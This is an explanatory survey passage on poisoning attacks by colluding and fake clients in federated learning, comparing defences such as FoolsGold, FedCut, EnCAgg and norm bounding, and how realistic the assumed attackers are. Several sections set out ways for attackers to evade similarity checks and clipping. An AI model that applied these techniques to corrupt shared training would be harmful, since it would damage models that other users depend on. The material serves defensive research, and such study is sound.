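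## Can a server catch colluders because they act too much alike?

Distance-based rules remove updates that lie far from the others, and colluders get past them by sending updates that lie close together. A server can instead treat close agreement as a warning sign. Honest clients train on different data and draw different random batches, so their updates differ. Colluders who push the model towards one goal must send updates that partly match, and the more the updates match, the easier the colluders are to find.

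### FoolsGold

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) introduced this approach in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* with FoolsGold, a defence against a single attacker who registers many clients, known as Sybils. They first showed that two Sybils could defeat plain averaging. Ten honest clients each held images of a different MNIST digit, and the Sybils trained on images of 1s labelled as 7s. One Sybil made the model read 36% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96%. Only one honest client had any 1s, so two Sybils outnumbered it.

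FoolsGold needs neither clean data nor an estimate of the number of attackers. The server adds up everything that client $i$ has sent so far into a vector $H_i$ and computes the cosine similarity between every two clients:

$$cs_{ij}=\frac{\langle H_i,H_j\rangle}{\lVert H_i\rVert\,\lVert H_j\rVert}.$$

Two Sybils may point in different directions in one round because they train on random batches, but these differences shrink relative to the shared goal as the sum grows. The cosine ignores length, so a Sybil can't look different just by scaling its update. The server then computes

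$$\alpha_i=1-\max_j cs_{ij},$$

divides these values by the largest of them, and turns each result into a weight $\kappa\left[\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5\right]$, cut off at 0 and 1. A "pardoning" step beforehand lowers the similarity score of a client whose match has an even closer match elsewhere. This protects an honest client that somewhat resembles a Sybil, since Sybils resemble each other more.

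At the default $\kappa=1$, if at least one client resembles no other client, the formula gives no weight to clients with a similarity above 0.62 and full weight to those with a similarity below 0.38.

In Fung and colleagues' tests, 990 Sybils failed to overpower ten honest clients on MNIST. Five Sybils got fewer than 1% of the targeted images misclassified, whether the honest clients held entirely different classes or the same mix. In most of these tests, the defence compared only the clients' current updates, not their history of past updates. In a separate test with single-image batches and some honest data mixed in, the Sybils succeeded unless the defence used that history.

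FoolsGold does worst against a lone attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. Fung and colleagues therefore combined it with Multi-Krum, configured for one attacker. The combination stopped a lone attacker and five Sybils at the same time, which neither rule could do alone.

The server has to see every update separately and compare all pairs. This took under 1.5 seconds with 50 clients, but *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the work grows with the square of the number of clients. Fifty clients form 1,225 pairs, and 10,000 clients form about 50 million.

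### A fixed limit on similarity

A server that wants protection from both lone attackers and colluders faces a conflict, because outlier rules remove updates that differ and FoolsGold discounts updates that agree. Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue that simply combining them rejects honest clients. They propose a fixed limit on similarity for colluders and a comparison between clients only for outliers. The colluding score of client $k$ is the number of other clients whose updates $g_j$ point in nearly the same direction:

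$$cs_k=\sum_{j\ne k}\mathbb 1\left[\cos(g_k,g_j)>0.8\right].$$

The server rejects every client with a score above zero, so a single match is enough. (The published formula doesn't exclude $j=k$, but every client matches itself, so the exclusion must be intended.)

The other three parts of the defence choose clients with a good record, remove outliers along the direction of greatest variation, and clean the remaining updates with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce previously accepted updates. With 15 of 50 clients running LIE on CIFAR-10, the whole defence reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for FLTrust, 50.5% for the median and 10.0% for Krum. Plain averaging without an attack reached 75.5%.

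The colluding score accounts for only part of this advantage, since accuracy under LIE was still 68.6% without it. LIE is the easiest case for such a score, because all its clients send the same vector and so have a similarity of exactly 1. Wan and colleagues did not test colluders who keep their similarity just below 0.8.

### FedCut

*FedCut* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) looks for groups instead of pairs. It assumes that every honest update lies within some distance $\kappa$ of the honest mean, and sorts attacks by whether the corrupted updates lie inside this range and whether they lie close together. For each type, the table gives an example with 70 honest and 30 corrupted clients, and the number of groups FedCut finds.

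| Attack type | Corrupted updates | Example | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Outside the honest range, far apart | Large random noise | 31 |
| Clustered away from honest updates | Outside the range, in one or more tight groups | All send the same value | 2 |
| Mimicking honest updates | Inside the range, nearly identical | All copy one honest client | 70 |
| Mixed | Any combination | 5 send noise, 5 the same value, 20 copy | 80 |

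FedCut treats clients as points in a graph and links every two of them with a strength that falls with the distance between their updates:

$$A_{ij}^t=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert g_i^t-g_j^t\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades, and $t$ is the round. The server divides the clients into groups $B_1,\dots,B_c$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\frac{W^t(B_i,\overline{B_i})}{\mathrm{Vol}^t(B_i)},$$

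where $W^t$ measures the links between a group and all other clients, and $\mathrm{Vol}^t$ is the total strength of its members' links. The sum is small when clients have strong links within their group and weak links outside it. Because it covers all rounds, a single noisy round has little effect on the division.

To find the number of groups, the server computes the eigenvalues of the normalised link matrix. Each well-separated group produces an eigenvalue close to 1, so the server looks for the largest drop between consecutive eigenvalues. It chooses $\sigma$ from a preset range to make this drop as large as possible. It then divides the clients into that number of groups and averages the updates of the largest one.

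Mimics need separate treatment because their copies are much closer together than honest updates are. In the example, the 30 copies and the client they copy form one group, and the other 69 honest clients each form their own. When the number of groups exceeds half the number of clients, the server treats any group with several members as mimics, cuts their links to the other clients, and looks for the remaining attackers.

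The next table shows accuracy in per cent when 30 of 100 clients are corrupted and all clients have similar data. The averages cover nine attacks and one attack-free run. K-means here divides the clients into two groups and keeps the larger one.

| Defence | MNIST: average | MNIST: worst | Fashion-MNIST: average | Fashion-MNIST: worst | CIFAR-10: average | CIFAR-10: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
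| FedCut | 92.2 | 91.9 | 89.4 | 87.5 | 66.7 | 63.1 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 90.1 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| FLTrust | 85.3 | 72.2 | 85.5 | 75.8 | 51.4 | 12.4 |
| Krum | 85.1 | 41.1 | 77.2 | 10.0 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| K-means | 75.7 | 22.4 | 75.3 | 17.9 | 44.1 | 10.5 |

FedCut has the highest average accuracy and by far the highest worst-case accuracy on every dataset. But some of its advantage has nothing to do with collusion. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the worst attack for both Divide-and-Conquer and K-means was random noise from independent clients. CIFAR-10 gives stronger evidence that FedCut helps against collusion, because LIE defeated Divide-and-Conquer and FLTrust on that dataset, while FedCut kept 68.4% accuracy. FedCut's worst results all came from clients that reversed their gradients.

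FedCut also did well when clients' data differed. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy fell by no more than 3%, even when the data differed greatly between clients.

Its convergence guarantee covers fewer cases than these tests. The guarantee assumes that attackers outside the honest range are many times $\kappa$ away from the honest mean, and it relies on the mimic step to remove colluders inside the range. Gu and colleagues count a single attacker inside the range as honest. None of the four types includes colluders who stay inside the range but are as far apart from each other as honest clients are.

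### Attackers that change their behaviour

Colluders can also behave honestly in some rounds, so the number of harmful updates is unpredictable. A rule that removes a fixed number of clients every round then discards honest clients when few colluders attack and misses attackers when many do. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case, in which malicious clients may share gradients but each decides every round whether to attack.

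This defence requires the server to know for certain that at least two clients are honest. The server reduces each update to two numbers, its position along the two directions in which the updates vary most, and links updates that lie within a certain distance of each other. It takes that distance from a pair of known honest clients, so the distance adapts as training proceeds. The server then identifies the honest group by its closeness to these clients.

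A chain of harmful updates could connect to the honest group if each link is short enough to pass. To prevent this, the server drops group members that are more than three times the linking distance from every known honest client. A small network then generates artificial points along the edge of the honest group, which help connect honest clients whose data is unusual. The server groups the updates again and averages only the real ones in the honest group.

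The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when up to 10% or 60% of clients attack in a round. FLGuardian is another defence that groups clients.

| Defence | LIE, 10% | Min-Max, 10% | LIE, 60% | Min-Max, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCAgg | 81.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 80.4 |
| FLGuardian | 80.4 | 80.1 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| FLTrust | 56.5 | 53.4 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| Krum | 73.3 | 71.4 | 17.2 | 17.1 |

When 10% of clients are malicious, EnCAgg is less than one point better than FLGuardian. Its large advantage at 60% depends on having a list of some honest clients, which FLGuardian and Krum don't use. With 20 clients and 60% malicious, only eight are honest, so a list of two would cover a quarter of them. Zhang and colleagues don't compare EnCAgg with training on the listed clients alone, which is the simplest way to use the list.

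The EnCAgg paper includes a test of an attack designed to defeat EnCAgg. The attack's updates look ordinary in the two directions that the server examines and do their harm in all the others. EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5% with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%. Plain averaging fell to 73.1% with 60%. The paper doesn't name the dataset, but it was probably MNIST, because no method exceeded about 82% on CIFAR-10. If so, the attack did more damage than LIE to both methods, since LIE with 60% malicious clients on MNIST left EnCAgg at 97.9% and plain averaging at 88.8%.

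### Varying the copies

Colluders can avoid looking too similar by adding a different component to each copy of a harmful update. If these components are at right angles to each other and to the harmful update, averaging largely removes them and leaves the harmful update. The following estimates are illustrative calculations from the rules' formulas, not test results.

Suppose another rule limits the length of every update. To keep their similarity at 0.8, colluders can put $\sqrt{0.8}\approx89\%$ of that length into the shared harmful part, so the colluding score reduces their strength by only 11%. FoolsGold gives full weight up to a similarity of about 0.38, so colluders can put about 62% of the length into the shared part and still get full weight. Without a limit on length, colluders could make their updates longer and lose no strength.

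The colluding score restricts colluders more when the server also uses Krum, because Krum favours updates that are close to their nearest neighbours, and varied copies are farther apart than identical ones. In the earlier example with ten colluders among 50 clients, identical copies could shift the mean by up to 1.27 standard deviations per parameter. If the copies have a similarity of 0.8, the limit falls to about 1.07, provided the gradient is small compared with the noise.

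FoolsGold compares the sums of clients' updates across rounds, which makes random variation less useful to colluders. If they choose new personal components in every round, these partly cancel in each client's sum, and a similarity of 0.38 in one round rises to 0.86 after ten. A colluder can avoid this by keeping the same personal component throughout, because it then grows in the sum as fast as the shared part.

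Fung and colleagues tested a pair of Sybils, one adding a noise vector and the other adding its negative. The attack succeeded when the server compared all parameters, but failed when it compared only the 10% or fewer that matter most to the model's output. Comparing as few as 1% made honest clients look like colluders too. Restricting the comparison works because it ignores noise in parameters that don't affect the output, such as those for the black borders of digit images. Noise that is strong in the important parameters as well would be harder to filter out.

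FedCut makes varied copies much less effective. To avoid forming a tight group, colluders need as much personal noise as honest clients have. In the simple model, a shift of $z$ standard deviations then puts them at a squared distance of $2+z^2$ from honest updates, compared with 2 between two honest clients or two colluders. A shift of half a standard deviation gives 2.25, and the graph can reveal that difference if it persists over many rounds. The attacker therefore has to use a smaller shift, which loses most of the benefit of pooling knowledge.

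### Splitting into groups

K-means fails when colluders form several groups, because it looks for only one group of attackers. Gu and colleagues divided 30 colluders into two to five groups on MNIST. When each client held different data, accuracy was 31% to 54% with K-means and 91.6% to 92.1% with FedCut.

Splitting colluders into groups doesn't help against FoolsGold or the colluding score either, since both depend on a client's closest match, and two similar updates are enough to raise suspicion. It also weakens the attack, because groups that push in different directions partly cancel out. When clients held similar data, the median's accuracy rose from 73.3% against two groups to 79.3% against five, and the trimmed mean's rose from 72.7% to 78.9%.

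FedCut assumes that honest clients form the largest group. If differences in their data split 70 honest clients into groups of 25, 25 and 20, then 30 colluders acting together would be the largest group, and the server would average only their updates. Colluders would do better to stay together in that case, but FedCut's good results with uneven data suggest that it did not happen often in the tests.

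### Spreading harm over rounds

Fung and colleagues describe Sybils that track their similarity to one another under FoolsGold and send harmful updates only when it is low enough. In the other rounds, the Sybils send noise. An attacker who can send harmful updates in only a quarter of the rounds needs four times as many Sybils for the same influence. Fung and colleagues estimated that the most cautious version of this attack required at least ten Sybils for every honest client that opposed it, compared with slightly more than one under plain averaging. They based this estimate on how often two Sybils could attack and did not test a larger group, but they concede that an attacker with enough Sybils can defeat FoolsGold.

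A defence that uses many past rounds can help an attacker who starts late. FedCut gives every past round equal weight when it groups clients. If colluders behave honestly for 900 rounds and then attack for 100, the attack accounts for only a tenth of the average. Wan and colleagues' client selection handles this better, because it uses a client's overall record or its last ten selections, whichever is worse. EnCAgg evaluates each round's updates separately, so past good behaviour doesn't help a client. These differences follow from the defences' rules. An attacker who waits this way must let its clients help to train the model for a long period first.

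### Momentum and centred clipping

Past updates can also reduce the room for disguise without identifying anyone. With momentum, client $i$ combines its new gradient $g_{i,t}$ with what it sent in the previous round:

$$m_{i,t}=(1-\beta)\,g_{i,t}+\beta\,m_{i,t-1}.$$

At $\beta=0.9$, independent noise in the momentum settles at about 23% of its original size. An attacker that hides within the honest spread must shrink its shift to match. But momentum can't reduce differences between clients' data. If those differences account for three quarters of the variance between clients, the spread falls by only 13%.

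Centred clipping, which did well against the mimic attack, uses the server's previous result $v$ as its reference point. With a clipping radius of $\tau$, the new result is

$$v_{\text{new}}=v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(m_i-v)\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i-v\rVert}\right).$$

No client can move the result by more than $\tau/n$ in one round, but colluders can add up their shares, and the shifted result becomes the next reference point. Suppose that 20% of clients always push in the same direction and that the honest mean stays constant. The result then settles at a distance from the honest mean of about a quarter of the typical honest deviation, or more if the radius is large. A smaller radius slows the attack down but doesn't reduce this final error, because the server also clips the honest updates that would correct it. (This calculation is a simplification and does not come from the literature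 on centred clipping.)

Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) argue in *Byzantines can also Learn from History* that centred clipping "gives a false sense of security". Centred clipping had done well against LIE and inner-product manipulation, but both attacks were designed for gradients and ignored momentum. An attacker can work out the clipping's reference point from the models that the server sends to every client. The new attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation, uses this point to get past the clipping, and reduced image classification accuracy by up to 33%. It also worked against the trimmed mean and the geometric median. The attackers could work out honest clients' gradients, so the result is more relevant to the worst case than to ordinary attackers. Özfatura and colleagues also propose a defence against their attack.

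A later paper from the same group, *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024), describes a hybrid sparse attack that combines two kinds of disguise. The attack makes larger changes to a few parameters to which the network is especially sensitive, and small changes elsewhere that accumulate over rounds. The few large changes are meant to get past rules that measure total distance, and the many small ones to get past rules that examine each parameter, so a server that defends against only one part remains exposed.

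### Attacks that search for a way past each defence

Yang and colleagues' 2024 learning-based framework treats defences as constraints. Newer defences either shorten suspicious updates or filter them out, so the attacker searches for the most harmful update that avoids both. The framework got past three defences, two of which rely on earlier updates. MDAM has clients send momentum, while FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and flags clients that repeatedly deviate from the prediction.

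A colluder that pushes in the same direction every round looks honest to FLDetector, because its past updates predict its next one well. The same consistency makes colluders easier for FoolsGold to detect, because a constant shared direction makes the sums of their past updates more alike. If a server used both checks, an attacker would have to be consistent with its own past without resembling its accomplices. The fixed personal components described above could in principle satisfy both conditions, but each update would lose some of its strength.

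### Hiding the rule from the attacker

All these attacks become harder if the attacker doesn't know what the server will check. MixTailor, which Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues proposed in 2022, picks an aggregation rule at random from a pool in each round. The attacker may know the pool, but not which rule the server will use next. An update that passes one rule may fail another, so the attacker has to either weaken the update until it passes most of them or accept that it will often fail. Fung and colleagues suggest a similar change to FoolsGold, where the server would compare random subsets of each client's updates.

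MixTailor's random choice of rule keeps colluders from knowing which one the server will use, but many attacks only require seeing the honest updates. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests of Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, colluders who saw the honest updates but didn't know the rule still did more than four fifths as much damage as colluders who knew both. MixTailor should therefore help most against attacks that depend on the exact details of one rule, and less against LIE or Min-Max, whose updates are designed to look ordinary under any rule.

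### Honest clients that look like colluders

Similarity checks can also penalise honest clients with similar data, such as two phones in the same family. Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold penalised an honest client in one test on network traffic, even though there was only one attacker.

Wan and colleagues say that honest updates never become extremely similar in direction, even when clients' data have the same distribution. In the simple model, this holds only while the shared gradient is less than twice as long as the noise in one client's update. If the gradient is longer than that, the similarity between honest clients exceeds 0.8, and a server with a similarity limit of 0.8 rejects them all. With 4 of 20 clients corrupted, Krum's guarantee holds only if the gradient is at least about 9.5 times as long as the noise. The similarity between honest clients is then at least about 0.99,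 so a server can't have both Krum's guarantee and a similarity limit of 0.8.

Summing past updates makes this problem worse for FoolsGold, because noise also cancels in honest clients' sums. If the noise is ten times as long as a constant shared gradient, two honest clients have a similarity of 0.01 in a single round but 0.5 after 100 rounds. When all clients are equally similar, FoolsGold's rescaling restores their full weight. But if nine honest clients have a similarity of 0.6 to each other and a tenth client resembles none of them, each of the nine gets a weight of about 0.09 and the tenth gets 1. The tenth client, which may be a lone attacker, then has 54% of the total weight.

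An attacker could also use these checks to get honest clients rejected. Under the colluding score, if a colluder copies an honest client's update, the server rejects both. Fifteen colluders who each copied a different client could remove 15 of 35 honest clients, and the server's selection step would then choose those clients less often in later rounds. The attacker would need to see the updates in time to copy them, which Wan and colleagues' threat model allows, although they did not test this attack. FedCut limits the damage when all colluders copy one client, but it still removes that client, which may hold the only examples of a rare class.

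## How realistic are the attackers that these studies assume?

Most of the experiments described so far corrupt between 10% and 60% of the clients. In a keyboard app with a billion installations, a quarter of the clients would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Back to the Drawing Board* to argue that research has overstated the threat. Two of the four had designed the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks, and the other two worked at Google, which uses federated learning for its Gboard keyboard.

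### How many clients could an attacker control?

They distinguish two kinds of federation. A cross-device federation has thousands to billions of clients, which are phones or other devices, and the server picks a small fraction of them each round. A cross-silo federation has at most about 100 clients, which are organisations such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round. The table compares what they consider plausible with what earlier studies of untargeted attacks assumed.

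| | Plausible in production | Earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 1,000 to 10 billion devices, or 2 to 100 organisations | 50 to 100 |
| Clients in each round | A small fraction of devices, or all organisations | All |
| Clients with poisoned data | Up to 0.1% | 20% to 50% |
| Clients sending manipulated updates | Up to 0.01% | 20% to 50% |

The limit is lower for manipulated updates because the attacker must control the device itself, not only its data. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone with that much control could make money from it more directly. An insider who could corrupt a tenth of the clients or more could probably take over the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against that. They consider manipulated updates from organisations unrealistic, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their systems.

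These limits are expert judgements based on surveys of the field and discussions among specialists, not on a count of corrupted clients in a real system. Even if the limits were ten times too low, the attacker's share of clients would still be far below 20%.

To test these conditions, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 34,000 clients on FEMNIST, 5,000 on Purchase and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and drew 25 or 50 per round. They report these accuracies, in per cent, for plain averaging.

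| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% with poisoned data | 0.01% with manipulated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The table's FEMNIST row, which gives a 10-point loss, is doubtful because the paper's detailed results put the losses at about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for manipulated updates. A 10-point loss would also be hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that plain averaging is highly robust, since it calls a drop from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a production system.

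Simple defences did much better. With the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum or norm bounding, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one point at these shares of corrupted clients, and in most settings this held at 1% too. Norm bounding shortens any update $\Delta$ longer than a threshold $\tau$ by multiplying it by $\tau/\lVert\Delta\rVert$, then averages all the updates. It takes about as much computation as plain averaging, whereas Multi-Krum's computation grows with the square of the number of clients in a round, and a round can have up to 5,000 clients in production. Without an attack, norm bounding did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Krum reduced it by almost 40 points. In a longer test, with 0.1% of clients sending manipulated updates for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm bounding and did not fall with the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum.

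One study found that limiting how many examples each client may train on is enough to defend against poisoned data. This limit should be easy to enforce, because a client that alters only its data still runs the genuine training program, which can apply the limit.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusions cover only untargeted attacks. They note that attackers can plant a backdoor by flipping labels, even in systems with advanced defences, although label flipping hardly affects overall accuracy in their tests.

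### How much protection does a small draw give?

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the results for plain averaging to the small number of clients drawn each round. If corrupted clients are rare, most rounds include none. But the researchers also say that a single manipulated update, once drawn, stops plain averaging from learning anything further. Both statements can be true. With three corrupted clients among 34,000 and 50 clients drawn per round, a corrupted client takes part about once in 230 rounds, but the chance that at least one takes part during the 500 rounds of training is about 89%.

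Most such runs should therefore end with a ruined model. The reported accuracy stays high because it is the model's highest accuracy during the run, which may come just before the attack. This measure is fair if the server notices the collapse and restores an earlier model, but it doesn't show that the model stays accurate under attack.

The protection also weakens when the server draws more clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are corrupted and the server draws 5,000 per round, at least one corrupted client takes part in about 39% of rounds. Plain averaging would then fail almost immediately, but norm bounding would not, because one client among 5,000 can move the average by at most $\tau/5000$.

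Small draws can even help an attacker who controls many clients. Suppose that 20% of a large federation is corrupted and the server draws 20 clients per round. On average, four of the 20 are corrupted, but the number varies:

- More than four are corrupted in about 37% of rounds, so a server that sets Krum's $f$ to the average often sets it too low.
- Nine or more are corrupted in about 1% of rounds. Krum can tolerate at most eight among 20 clients, so no setting of $f$ would cover these rounds.
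- Half or more are corrupted in about 0.26% of rounds, or about five rounds in 2,000.

Colluders who make up more than half of the clients drawn for a round can set the coordinate-wise median to any value, so one such round can ruin the model unless the server also limits the length of updates. If 10% of all clients are corrupted, half or more of those drawn will be corrupted only about once in 140,000 rounds, an illustrative figure that assumes random draws. A rule that looks safe at the average share of corrupted clients can therefore fail in the few rounds when colluders are a majority, but such rounds are extremely rare at the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible.

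### Fake clients

The argument so far depends on corrupted clients being genuine devices that an attacker has taken over. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems can keep out Sybils (fake clients), and say that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning. Other researchers study systems that can't keep Sybils out.

In MPAF, which Cao and Gong proposed in 2022, the attacker picks a random, useless model $w'$ and has every fake client send

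$$\lambda\,(w'-w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the current shared model and $\lambda$ a large factor. Every fake client thus pulls the model towards the same bad target, and the attacker needs no data and no knowledge of other clients' updates. PoisonedFL, which also uses fake clients, was designed to correct a weakness of attacks that coordinate clients only within a round. Their harmful updates can point in different directions in different rounds and partly cancel, so PoisonedFL keeps the direction the same throughout training.

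In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) compare the cost of fake and genuine clients. They agree that attackers can't inject large numbers of fake clients into systems such as Gboard, but think that applications built on third-party software may be vulnerable. They also propose a mixed attack, in which the attacker takes over a few genuine clients, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to many fake clients. The attacker then uses these images to calculate realistic updates and applies the tailored attacks from *Manipulating the Byzantine*.

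Their cost model assumes that controlling a device costs $1 and that only one device in 100 holds real data for the task. A genuine client therefore costs $100 and a fake one $1. In the mixed attack, the devices without real data serve as fake clients at no extra cost. The table shows the cost of each attack and the accuracy it left on CIFAR-10. The experiments started with about 1,000 honest clients, drew 25 clients per round and used the coordinate-wise median as the defence. Accuracy without an attack was 76.1%, and random guessing would give 10%.

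| Attacker's clients | 10% malicious: cost | 10% malicious: accuracy | 20% malicious: cost | 20% malicious: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake only | $112 | 49.0% | $251 | 32.8% |
| One genuine, the rest fake | $111 | 33.5% | $250 | 13.3% |
| Three genuine, the rest fake | $300 | 34.4% | $300 | 11.7% |
| Five genuine, the rest fake | $500 | 33.5% | $500 | 11.5% |
| Genuine only | $10,000 | 33.1% | $20,000 | 10.6% |

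With data from a single genuine client, the attacker did practically as much damage as with data from a hundred, at about one ninetieth of the cost. That client had no images for three of the ten classes and only one photo of an aeroplane, so the generated aeroplanes were just noisy copies of it. Yet when the attacker reused the original images of five genuine clients without a generator, accuracy with 10% malicious clients fell only to 65.1%. Mozaffari and colleagues explain that copied data produce updates too similar to help the attacker find a strong attack, which suggests that variety matters more than realism.

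The damage depends on the aggregation rule and the dataset. With 10% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum lost only 1.3 points to fake clients alone, 35.2 to one genuine client with 110 fakes, and 49.3 to 100 genuine clients. On FEMNIST, the median lost 2.5 points to fake clients and 4.7 to the cheapest mixed attack.

The experiments also show that norm bounding is not enough against many malicious clients. With 10% genuine corrupted clients on CIFAR-10, the model lost 37 percentage points of accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, and 74 points at a threshold of 2.0, which left it at chance. Without an attack, the lower threshold reduced accuracy from 83.7% to 78.9%. Attackers gain influence late in training because honest updates become shorter than the threshold, while attackers can still send updates of the full permitted length.

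The prices in the table are low because the federation is small. To control 10% of all clients, an attacker needs one fake client for every nine honest ones. At a dollar per fake client, that costs about $111 for 1,000 honest clients, $111,000 for a million and $111 million for a billion. The attack would therefore be very expensive against Gboard, even if Gboard had no protection against Sybils.

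### Attackers that don't communicate

*XFED*, published in April 2026, still assumes that a fifth of the clients are corrupted, but not that they coordinate. It argues that constant communication among 200,000 devices would be costly and easy to detect. It attributes this view to Shejwalkar and colleagues, but they explicitly assume that corrupted clients can exchange data and updates, and object mainly to the number of devices. Removing communication doesn't make 200,000 devices easier to obtain.

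The definition of a non-collusive attack compares what the corrupted clients know. Let $\mathcal K_i$ be everything client $i$ uses to create its update, and $\mathcal P_i$ what it knew before the round, including its program, its own data and earlier shared models. The attack is non-collusive if, for every two corrupted clients $i$ and $j$,

$$(\mathcal K_i-\mathcal P_i)\cap(\mathcal K_j-\mathcal P_j)=\emptyset.$$

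The malicious clients are not allowed to share any new private information, but they can use a program that someone installed on all of them beforehand, because it counts as prior knowledge.

#### Staying within the honest range

Each corrupted client first trains honestly and obtains a model $\varphi^b$. It then sends

$$\varphi^m=\varphi^b-\mu\,\frac{\varphi^b}{\lVert\varphi^b\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ sets how far the result lies from the honest model. A variant uses only the signs of the parameters, and usually does less damage.

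Other attacks choose the size of the shift from several clients' updates. Here the client uses the changes between successive shared models, assuming these are about as large as the differences between honest clients. For each parameter, it takes the median of the last eight changes and adds four times their median absolute deviation (the typical distance from that median). The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$. Using medians keeps one unusual round from distorting the estimate.

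The simple model from earlier, a common mean plus independent noise, suggests this is a cautious choice. With 100 clients, averaging reduces the noise in the shared model's changes to a tenth of that in one client's update. Four median absolute deviations are about 2.7 standard deviations, so each parameter is shifted by about 0.27 standard deviations of an honest update. The squared distance from a corrupted update to an honest one is then about $2.07\sigma^2d$, compared with $2\sigma^2d$ between two honest ones.

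#### Results

The next table shows by how many percentage points the attack reduced accuracy when 20% of clients were corrupted and all clients took part in every round. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and HAR contains movement data from 30 people's phones. Clipped Clustering and SignGuard both group similar updates and keep the largest group. FreqFed looks for unusual patterns in how clients change the parameters.

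| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase | HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 | 43.0 | 25.3 | 76.5 | 67.5 | 60.1 |
| Median | 12.2 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 26.1 | 36.3 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 12.2 | 21.7 | 51.2 | 43.4 | 15.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 10.2 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 17.5 | 10.5 |
| Clipped Clustering | 80.1 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 63.2 | 68.9 | 44.3 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 43.0 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 68.0 | 44.4 |
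| FLAME | 79.2 | 44.2 | 66.1 | 67.5 | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| FreqFed | 80.9 | 47.1 | 65.8 | 29.9 | 68.3 | 51.3 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 53.6 | 56.0 | 6.8 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 1.8 |

*XFED* claims to bypass eight defences, all those in the table except plain averaging and FLTrust. The claim is convincing for Clipped Clustering, SignGuard, FLAME and FreqFed. These four did no better than plain averaging on MNIST, which suggests that they accepted nearly all the corrupted updates. The claim is weaker for Multi-Krum, which limited the loss to between 10 and 22 points. FLTrust did best, but it needs clean data on the server, and its loss on Purchase doubled to 17.1 points when one class dominated those data.

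Multi-Krum's better result fits the simple model. Each attacker's update still contains its own noise, which colluders could reduce by averaging, and the extra distance of $0.07\sigma^2d$ is larger than the chance variation in a big network. In the model, Multi-Krum would therefore reject every attacker, but its actual losses show that real updates are less regular than the model assumes.

Against the older robust rules, the new attack often did no better than attacks that collude. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 51.2 points under the trimmed mean, compared with 52.4 for Fang and colleagues' attack, and by 21.9 points under Multi-Krum, compared with 22.4 for LIE. Its largest advantages were against newer defences such as FLAME, under which it lowered accuracy on MNIST by 79.2 points, compared with 34.1 for the best older attack.

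*XFED* also reports tests on Purchase in which only 1% of 10,000 clients were drawn per round. Multi-Krum lost 40.2 points under the attack and the trimmed mean lost 61.0, much more than when every client took part. One reason may be that a draw of 100 clients contains more than the expected 20 attackers in about 44% of rounds. The attacks that use fake clients were also effective in this test, and Multi-Krum lost 41.4 points under PoisonedFL and 45.2 under MPAF.

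These tests seem to give each attacker more information than it would have in practice. The attack needs successive shared models, and *XFED* assumes that the server sends every model to every client. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that only the clients selected for a round receive that round's model. On the Purchase dataset, the server would select each client about five times in 500 rounds, and almost never twice in a row. The corrupted clients could share the models they miss with each other, but that would be collusion as *XFED* defines it.

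*XFED* disputes the conclusion that plain averaging is good enough for real systems, but its experiments don't test the conditions behind that conclusion. They corrupt at least 1% of clients, which is 100 times the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues set for manipulated updates.

### Is a plan made in advance still collusion?

Clients running this attack are colluding in the sense used here, which includes sharing a plan. They use the same program, the same rule for choosing a direction and the same settings. They don't exchange messages, because whoever wrote the program has already made their decisions.

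Taken literally, the formulas also make the attackers' directions nearly identical. Each attacker moves in the opposite direction to its whole local model, and all local models start from the shared model that the server sends out, which gives the attackers a common reference point. If the shared model's parameter vector is 50 times as long as each client's own change, and those changes are unrelated, the cosine similarity between two attackers' directions is above 0.999. All the attackers shrink the model towards zero, much as MPAF's fake clients pull it towards a random model.

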